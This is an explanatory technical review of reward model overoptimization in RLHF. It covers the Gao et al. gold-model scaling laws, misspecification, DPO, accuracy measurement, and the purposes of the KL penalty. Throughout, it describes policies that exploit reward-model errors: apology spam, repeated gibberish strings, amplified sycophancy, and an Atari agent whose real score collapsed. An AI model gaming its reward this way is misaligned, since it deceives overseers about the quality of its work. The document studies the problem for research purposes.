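Huang and colleagues connect the chi-squared divergence to the amount of data an algorithm needs through a coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses drawn from π, which equals 1 + χ². In the example, the coefficient is 2 for a policy that always gives the good answer and 1,000 for one that always gives the harmful answer. The guarantee for an algorithm that simply maximizes the learned reward depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies it might choose. With a suitably cautious algorithm, the number of comparisons needed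 to match a good policy depends only on that policy's own coefficient. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that overoptimization comes partly from using the existing data poorly, not only from a lack of information in the data.

### Why the errors favor the policy

Optimization weights each response by exp(r/β), which equals exp(v/β) × exp(e/β), so the weight grows with the proxy's error e as well as with the true value v. By contrast, a policy change unrelated to the proxy's errors would leave the average error unchanged, however large the change.

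If all responses are equally good and the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises the average error by σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). This increase equals σ√(2KL), the most that the KL bound allows, so no other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher average error.

The three-response example shows how much the direction of a policy change matters. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy is 0.56 nats from the reference and has a true value of 0.749. Another policy at the same distance gives the good answer 97% of the time and the mediocre one otherwise, with almost no error and a true value of 0.89. The KL penalty is the same for both policies, but the first has a higher proxy reward.

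Optimizing a proxy therefore resembles adversarial search more than chance drift, but the policy doesn't need to intend anything, because repeated updates toward higher scores are enough to carry it away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

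*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an actual reinforcement learning run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies because they scored highly, and the run collapsed.

Such a response can matter even if the policy rarely finds it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in any behavior under the optimal policy is proportional to the behavior's covariance with the exponential weight under the reference policy. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, therefore increases if agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. As the penalty weakens, these averages depend more on the highest scores, so a few rare agreeing responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of change. Sycophancy could then fall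 under light optimization and rise under heavy optimization of the same reward model. If the reference policy almost always corrects the user, or almost always agrees, there is little variation to amplify.

Optimization can also raise the average error when the reward model is no less accurate on new responses than on old ones. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy. The optimal policy has a higher average of both but the same spread of each, so the reward model ranks pairs from the trained policy exactly as accurately as pairs from the reference. The true value still rises, though by less than the proxy reward. A growing gap between proxy and true reward therefore doesn't establish that the reward model is less accurate on the trained policy's responses. Researchers need to test that separately, for instance by measuring how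 well it ranks pairs of those responses.

### Why unlimited data may not help

In the three-response example, more comparisons from the reference policy could correct the harmful response's score. But Ackermann and colleagues argue that even unlimited data can leave an error when the reward model is misspecified. As the data grow, training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the reference policy, while the policy update needs the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current policy. By definition, the first set can't do better than the second on pairs from the current policy, and when the model is misspecified it generally does worse.

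Suppose an answer with c caveats has quality 4c − c². Quality rises from 0 to 3 to 4 for zero, one and two caveats, then falls to 3, 0 and −5 for three, four and five. The reward model can only multiply the number of caveats by a constant. If the reference policy writes up to two caveats, the best constant is positive, and even ten billion comparisons of its answers would only estimate that constant more precisely. Reinforcement learning then adds caveats without limit, even though the best constant for answers with three to five caveats would be negative.

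A reward model that also includes the square of c is well specified, and it avoids the problem in the limit of infinite data. For each pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability of preference, so parameters that achieve this for every pair minimize the loss under any mixture of pairs. This contrast between well-specified and misspecified models goes back to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift, which Ackermann and colleagues cite for their interpretation.

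With limited data, though, a shift can cause large errors even in a well-specified model. The well-specified model learns the curve from two differences, the gain from the first caveat (3) and the gain from the second (1). It estimates the quality at five caveats by extrapolation, as ten times the second gain minus five times the first, which correctly gives −5. An error of 0.1 in the second gain becomes an error of 1 at five caveats.

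Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models generally can't represent human preferences exactly. This is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, and the mismatch matters less if larger networks come closer to the true function. Their inequality also compares losses in predicting preferences, and doesn't show how large the difference is or how much quality is lost as a result. They reweight the old comparisons toward the current policy, but acknowledge that a corrected reward model doesn't ensure an optimal policy.

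### Low training error and large regret

Ackermann and colleagues relate their argument to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2025). They summarize that paper as showing that a reward model with a small training error can, under distribution shift, lead to a policy with a large regret, meaning that the policy's true value is far below that of the best available policy.

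In the three-response example, a policy optimized with no KL penalty always gives the harmful response, so its regret is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The reward model's average absolute error on the reference policy's output is 1.9 times the probability that the reference policy gives the harmful response. We can make this error as small as we like by choosing a reference policy that rarely gives that response, but the regret is still 0.8. So no fixed positive level of training error is safe for every reference policy.

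If we fix the reference policy first, a small enough error does guarantee a small regret. Let ε be the average absolute error and p the probability of the rarest response. The policy chooses a response over the best one only if the proxy scores it at least as high, so the regret can't exceed the sum of the absolute errors on those two responses. The average ε weights each error by its response's probability, which is at least p, so the sum is at most ε/p. In the example, this bound guarantees a regret below 0.3 only if the average error is below 0.0003, about a sixth of its actual value.

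For language models, this guarantee is almost useless for individual responses, because any particular long answer is so improbable. It makes more sense to apply the argument to kinds of response. If the reference policy writes a harmful kind once in a million tries, keeping the regret below 0.3 would still require an average error below 0.0000003. In any test set, people's disagreements about ordinary responses would hide an error that small.

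## What do controlled experiments on overoptimization show?

To plot how overoptimization develops, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training. Quality often differs only slightly between points, so measuring it at each one would take many human labels. Gao and colleagues used their gold model in place of human labels, and much of the later work copies their design.

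### The gold-model experiment

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human demonstrations, wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, and the gold model always labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They discarded two smaller proxies that performed barely better than chance.

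They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using PPO in some runs and best-of-n sampling in others, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average. The reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

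### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic explain why the square root is a natural scale in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change but reward grows in proportion to it, so reward should rise roughly in a straight line with d, as it did in their own training runs.

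The curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where the coefficients a and b depend on the optimization method and the reward model. The a term describes the early gain, and the b term the loss that eventually overtakes it.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero where log d = a/b − 1. At that point a − b log d equals b, so the curve's height is b times d.

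| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| All gains lost at d = | a/b | exp(a/b) |

A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score under best-of-n sampling, but by the paper's formula, the score reaches its maximum at a/(2b).

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to predict. When a = 1, reducing b by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.2, moves the best-of-n peak from 4 nats to 6.25. In the reinforcement learning formula, reducing b by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one.

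Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so, as they acknowledge, it probably fails close to the starting policy. A version with a finite slope there extrapolated much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted results in advance. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new gold scores followed the formula. The test range was limited, though. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so the sixtyfold increase in n raised d, the square root of the KL divergence, only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the formula to the early part of each curve and compare it with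 the later part, which is a weaker check because they had chosen the formula after seeing whole curves.

### Effects of model size and data

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy, while b fell as the proxies grew. Under the formula, lowering b makes the peak come later, and also makes it higher when a exceeds b. Gao and colleagues interpret the lower b as greater robustness to unfamiliar responses.

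More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to the chance loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass over 8,000, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. Gao and colleagues add that this threshold might be specific to their setup, since larger reward models didn't cross it noticeably earlier, contrary to other findings inside OpenAI. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, whether size or data produced that loss.

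Policy size made less difference than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so these results only suggest how policy size affects overoptimization.

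Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them. The same number of nats therefore did different amounts of harm under the two methods, so distance from the starting policy can't by itself explain why a reward model becomes inaccurate. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak. They conclude that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but can't be used to compare methods.

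Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise √(log M) by only about 9%. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

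Their explanation starts from a simplified model in which comparisons carry no information about responses that don't appear in them. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows very slowly with data. If the proxy gave each response its expected value given the comparisons, further optimization in this model would make the gold score level off but never fall. A decline therefore requires a proxy whose scores differ from these expected values, for instance by rating unseen responses too highly.

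### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some popular training methods never fit a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the optimal penalized policy and solves it for the reward. If the policy is optimal, the reward of a response y equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. DPO uses this expression in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels, so training fits the policy's probabilities directly to the recorded choices.

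*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC replaces it with a hinge loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization comparisons, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

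The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse as they trained on the rest. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately the policy's implied rewards predicted the recorded preferences. With IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

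Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss function that leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The data contain one comparison of A and B that A won, one that B won, and none with C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that writes A and B half the time each has the same loss as one that writes C 98% of the time and the others 1% each. Rafailov and colleagues checked this in a toy problem where a small network chose among three actions at each step and learned from a single comparison of two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the comparison.

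DPO trains on the same pairs throughout, and no reward model scores the policy's new responses. The policy therefore cannot move a reward model onto unfamiliar inputs, yet the curve still rises and then falls, as it does in RLHF. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fit this curve with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), did about as well. A rise followed by a fall is thus poor evidence for any particular mechanism. DPO and ordinary RLHF do share a broader weakness, because their comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses and behavior on the rest depends on how the network generalizes.

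### Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses

The error claim is about how often the reward model correctly ranks pairs of responses from successive policies, and none of these curves measures that.

Ackermann and colleagues define accuracy this way and track it in a problem without language. The policy picks a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units. The reward model starts out accurate near the initial policy but soon becomes inaccurate as the policy moves, while the true reward rises and then drops. A four-unit network can't represent such a surface, so the setup guarantees the misspecification that their theory assumes. For language models, they report win rates and gold scores, which improved when they corrected the reward model for the shift.

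Bai and colleagues measured something closer to this on real human preferences. Their final preference model (their name for a reward model) agreed with people on 74% of test comparisons from their early models, 70% of those from responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The decline is in the predicted direction, but unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for it because the model had trained on all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues think instead that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. A fall in accuracy during training therefore doesn't by itself show that distribution shift is the cause. A fairer test would compare the old reward model with one trained on the new policy's responses, using the same pairs, and attribute only the difference in their accuracy to the shift.

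Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained policies against the "train" model and scored the same responses with the "test" model. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Smaller preference models were less robust, and policies trained against them ended up with poor scores from the largest preference model, which had 52 billion parameters.

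The split detects errors that are specific to one half of the data and that the policy has learned to exploit. If both halves led to the same mistake, such as overrating a confident tone, the two scores would rise together and the split would not reveal it. Bai and colleagues call these correlated failures and say they make the experiment inconclusive. The gap between the scores therefore probably understates the total error. It also doesn't separate the effect of distribution shift from that of noise in a finite sample, which can make a reward model misjudge familiar responses as well as new ones.

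Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy taken during training. The policies improved a good deal, but not by the amount the preference model predicted. They attribute a significant part of the discrepancy to distribution shift. Another of their results suggests that unfamiliar inputs aren't always damaging. Nearly all the comparisons used to train the preference model came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the responses of much smaller policies were unfamiliar to it from the first step. Training was less stable for these small policies, but even models more than fifty times smaller improved.

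Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards in reinforcement learning environments that did not involve language. They ran two snapshots of each agent for 30 episodes each, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agents but still high, even though reward hacking occurred. One likely reason is that some episodes are easier than others, which raises both rewards whatever the agent does. Pooling responses to easy and hard prompts could inflate the correlation for language models in the same way. The reward model's ability to rank several answers to the same prompt is more relevant, because reinforcement learning can change the answers but not the prompts.

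*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the reward's accuracy during training and found no deterioration. The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps on questions with known answers, using a judge calibrated to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers could check all 25,600 responses in a run against the answer key, which the judge never saw. The policy's answers changed during training, but the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. Among answers to the same question, the judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than an uncalibrated judge did, at every level of difficulty. However, 100 steps may be too few to produce overoptimization, and correctness is easier to define than helpfulness.

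How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy improvement also depends on the data used to measure it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy, as judged by a separate model treated as ground truth. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, where higher accuracy went with smaller gains. This fits the distribution-shift explanation, since a benchmark's responses can differ from the policy's in important ways. Even on-policy accuracy doesn't fully determine how well a reward model trains a policy, however. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a proxy trained the policy better than the ground-truth reward did in the first couple of epochs.

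Studies of newer kinds of reward model still mostly report curves. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that are themselves language models and may reason before they judge. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two rating scales aren't comparable. The paper explicitly avoids inferring from this result either a mechanism or a decline in quality as people would judge it.

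### What a gold model leaves out

The main limitation of using a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Human labelers get tired, disagree and reward answers that merely look right, whereas the gold model in the main experiments gave perfectly consistent labels. Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels and found a similar curve with a slightly looser fit, but random noise doesn't reproduce a systematic human bias.

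The gold model is also a neural network trained on a finite set of human comparisons. When a policy drifts toward strange responses, the gold model has to extrapolate too, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues give an example where the prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked a sponge highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a description of a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than the sponge, though most people would surely rate the sponge higher.

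The proxy and gold models in the original experiment both had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may overrate some of the same responses, as could also happen with the split between training and test preference models. The gold curve would then fall later than human approval. Another network's scores may also be easier for a proxy to learn than human preferences, or harder if the gold model has quirks that no person shares. The simulation therefore gives no reliable estimate of how many nats of optimization a real reward model can withstand.

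Overoptimization also appears in tasks with an independent score. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers took the reward model from the best of several training runs, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's predicted performance climbed while its actual game score collapsed. The experiment used no gold model, so the collapse can't be an artifact of a simulated judge, although the result doesn't include the reward model's accuracy on the new agent's play.

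## Why does RLHF penalize divergence from the starting model?

Most RLHF recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and researchers have given several reasons for it. One is the distribution-shift explanation of overoptimization. The penalty may also preserve what the model learned in pretraining, make reinforcement learning approximate a Bayesian update, or keep training stable. The penalty's popularity is therefore weak evidence for the distribution-shift explanation.

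Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty in its now usual form. They trained GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In place of the reward r(x, y), the policy received

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

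where ρ is the model from which training started. If training has made a response five times as likely as it was under ρ, the policy loses 1.6β for writing it. If the response has become half as likely, the policy gains 0.69β. On average over the policy's own responses, the deduction is β times the KL divergence from ρ.

### Staying where the reward model is accurate

Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid". Stiennon and colleagues write that it keeps outputs from becoming "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". Ouyang and colleagues say only that they added it "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". All three groups give this as their reason for using the penalty rather than as an experimental result. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty far enough, people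 liked the summaries less, but a loss of fluency could explain this just as well as inaccurate reward scores.

The 2019 and 2020 papers also describe the penalty as an entropy bonus, meaning a reward for varied output. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's responses, and the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = −H(π) − E_π[log ρ(y)].

A policy can therefore lower its penalty by writing more varied responses or by writing responses that are likely under the starting model.

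### Preserving what the model learned from data

The penalty is older than its use with learned reward models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. During reinforcement learning, they maximized the reward minus the KL divergence from the note probabilities of a fixed copy of the original network.

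Earlier work on translation and dialogue used pretraining only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then overwrote the pretrained policy. Jaques and colleagues penalized divergence from that policy to preserve it, because hand-written rewards are often incomplete. A melody can follow every rule and still be dull, and the pretrained network has learned things that the rules leave out. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the pretrained network's. The penalty was useful even though the reward was a formula, with no training data for the policy to drift away from.

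Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for the same purpose in their style tasks. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic, so they call the penalty part of the task definition. In one experiment, the reward was a fixed classifier that scored how positive a text sounded, and the policy could optimize it directly. With no penalty, the policy continued unrelated story excerpts with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With only an entropy bonus, it produced more varied gibberish. Both policies averaged a score equivalent to 99.97% positive. This failure is also consistent with the accuracy argument, since the classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, which probably contained few strings like these.

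A bug in the same project shows the difference between fluency and quality more clearly. A code change accidentally made training minimize the reward while still favoring natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did little to prevent bad content that the starting model could already write.

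### The starting model as a Bayesian prior

If RLHF maximized reward alone, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a language model that generates only one text. Suppose two good answers are equally likely under the starting model and have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the first. With a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.1, the best policy gives the first 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%.

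The optimal policy is proportional to the reference probabilities times exp(r/β). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the starting model as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the trained policy as an approximation of the posterior. Maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the policy's KL divergence from the posterior, which is called variational inference. A larger β gives the evidence less weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest.

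This view usefully separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, the target can be the starting model's distribution with every cursing text removed. Engineers can then train a model toward that target, or sample from the starting model, discard any text that curses, and draw again.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from two observations that RLHF's training stage succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. First, maximizing reward without the divergence penalty has produced repetitive or less fluent text in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks. Second, Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as penalized reinforcement learning. The first observation is weaker evidence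 than it looks because no real task has a perfect reward, so errors in the rewards could have caused some of the degeneration.

The Bayesian view also doesn't explain why β should have any particular value, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on such settings. As β approaches zero, the posterior collapses onto the highest-scoring response, so the prior prevents collapse only if the evidence has limited weight. In practice, training may also stop well short of the posterior. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy for their known reward, and a significant gap remained after 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, though longer training largely closed it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the formal result probably doesn't hold when engineers stop at a chosen KL divergence instead of applying an explicit penalty.

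### Distance from the start and distance from the previous policy

PPO also limits how far a policy can move, but relative to the previous policy rather than the starting model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that taking several optimization steps on the same batch of samples often led to destructively large updates. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% from its value under the policy that generated the batch.

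Schulman and colleagues tested limits on policy change in seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was −0.39 with no limit, 0.82 with clipping, and at best 0.74 with a KL penalty measured from the previous policy. The limits helped even though the tasks supplied the true reward, so there was no reward model to exploit.

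RLHF with PPO normally uses clipping to limit each policy update and a KL penalty to limit the policy's total divergence from the starting model. Clipping slows the policy down, but many small updates can still add up to a large divergence. If the policy were a normal distribution with a moving mean and fixed variance, its KL divergence from the start would grow with the square of the distance the mean moved. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each would then take it 10 nats from the start if they all went in one direction, but only about 0.1 nats if their directions were random. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers pushes every update the same way, so clipping alone does little to stop overoptimization.

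Another reason to measure divergence from the starting model is that it can predict forgetting. Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* summarizes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who trained models on a new task and checked how much worse they became at old ones. The KL divergence between the initial and trained models, measured only on the new task's data, closely predicted this decline (R² = 0.96). Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is inherently biased toward solutions near the initial model, which Lambert treats as a form of regularization that needs no explicit penalty. The experiments don't test how much forgetting a divergence penalty prevents.

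Shenfeld and colleagues also put the starting model first in the divergence, whereas the RLHF penalty puts the trained policy first. Suppose a policy stops giving a kind of answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, and otherwise stays the same. The RLHF penalty adds only 0.01 nats, while the divergence with the starting model first becomes infinite. The RLHF penalty therefore penalizes new kinds of response heavily and lost ones lightly, which fits the accuracy argument better than the aim of preserving knowledge.

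### A controller that aims at a target divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. At each step their controller computes

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

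The target divergence was 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. With a target of 10, a measured divergence of 11 gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A divergence of 15 gives e = 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, β takes 35 steps to double. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same rule but multiplies e by 0.2 instead of 0.1, so β can double in 18 steps.

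The idea of adjusting β to reach a target distance came from PPO, which measures how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues instead measures the policy's total distance from the starting model ρ. In PPO, Schulman and colleagues doubled β if an update moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halved it if the update moved the policy less than the target divided by 1.5. Their targets were between 0.003 and 0.03 nats per update.

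The rule sets a target for the divergence rather than a ceiling, so if the policy is only 5 nats from the start, β keeps falling until the policy moves further, even if the extra reward is tiny. This makes some sense if the purpose is to keep the reward model accurate, because under the assumptions of the KL bound, a fixed divergence also limits how far the average error can rise. It fits the Bayesian view less well, since the weight of the evidence becomes whatever value brings the divergence to the target. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture based on the textbook, Lambert says that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or dropped the penalty entirely in many recipes for reasoning models.

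### Where the justifications disagree

The four purposes lead to different choices once the reward, the reference or the data change.

| Purpose of the penalty | With a perfect reward | Best reference | After retraining the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward model accurate | Drop the penalty | The models that wrote the comparison data | Move the reference toward the new data |
| Preserve fluency and knowledge | Drop it only if the reward covers both | The pretrained model | Keep the reference |
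| Supply a Bayesian prior | Keep the penalty | The best model available before the comparisons | Keep the reference |
| Stabilize updates | Keep the penalty | The previous policy | Move the reference at every update |

The closest thing to a perfect reward in current practice is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Developers often drop the penalty when training reasoning models this way, and Lambert connects its smaller role to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. That choice fits the accuracy argument, but it doesn't refute Korbak and colleagues. They concede that in translation or summarization, which resemble a math problem with one right answer, one could care only about the single best output. They also argue, however, that a full distribution conveys the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often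 poor.

A program of this kind is still an incomplete reward. It checks the answer but usually not whether the explanation is readable, and it does not score responses to prompts outside the training set. Preserving fluency and knowledge would therefore still be a reason to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, though not necessarily with a KL penalty.

### Which model should be the reference?

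This question hardly arose in the first experiments, because Ziegler and colleagues used the same model, ρ, to start training, to write the first responses for labelers, and to measure drift. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised fine-tuned model for all three purposes, but their comparisons also included summaries from the current policy, other baselines and the original Reddit authors. No single model represents that mixture, so the supervised model only roughly indicates where the reward model has training data.

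Ouyang and colleagues penalized divergence from the supervised model at each token, but performance still fell on public language benchmarks. To fix this, they trained the InstructGPT models with a second term that also rewards the policy for giving high probability to text from the pretraining data. The penalty covered only responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which plausibly explains why it failed to protect abilities that those prompts didn't exercise.

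Using the supervised model as the reference fits the accuracy argument. It also fits the Bayesian view, in which the result of one update, here supervised fine-tuning, becomes the prior for the next. It fits the aim of preserving pretrained knowledge least well, but the separate pretraining term serves that aim. If the reference were the pretrained model, the penalty would discourage the policy from answering prompts, because a pretrained model often continues a prompt instead of answering it. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has largely overlooked the choice of reference model, and that practitioners almost always use the initial supervised model. Lambert adds that engineers sometimes use an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

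### Should the reference move?

Moving the reference during training weakens the penalty. Training with reward r, reference ρ and penalty strength β gives an optimal policy proportional to ρ exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the reference for a second round with the same reward, the result is proportional to ρ exp(2r/β), and after k rounds it is proportional to ρ exp(kr/β). Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one round from the original reference with a penalty a tenth as strong. With enough rounds, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, as it would with no penalty. Jaques and colleagues draw a related contrast between their method and Ψ-learning, an earlier algorithm that uses the policy from the previous iteration as its reference. Ψ-learning solves the original reinforcement learning problem in cautious steps, while their fixed reference keeps information from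 the data.

Moving the reference also preserves old errors when the reward model improves between rounds. In the earlier three-response example, training at β = 0.5 raised the probability of the overrated harmful response from 0.1% to 1.2%. If new comparisons then correct its score, training again from the original reference lowers the probability to 0.03%. Training from the moved reference lowers it only to 0.28%, because that reference still reflects the old score. The moved reference gives a higher average quality, 0.83 against 0.79, but only because the total penalty is weaker. With β = 0.25, the original reference also reaches 0.83 and gives the harmful response a probability below 0.01%.

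OpenAI's early experiments kept the reference model fixed even as they collected new labels. Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times during training, using the newest policy's responses as well as the old ones, but always penalized distance from the starting model, ρ. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and still measured drift from the original supervised model. If the reward model's accuracy had been the only concern, they could have relaxed the penalty around newly labeled responses. A fixed reference fits the Bayesian view, in which better evidence doesn't change the prior, and the aim of keeping the text fluent.

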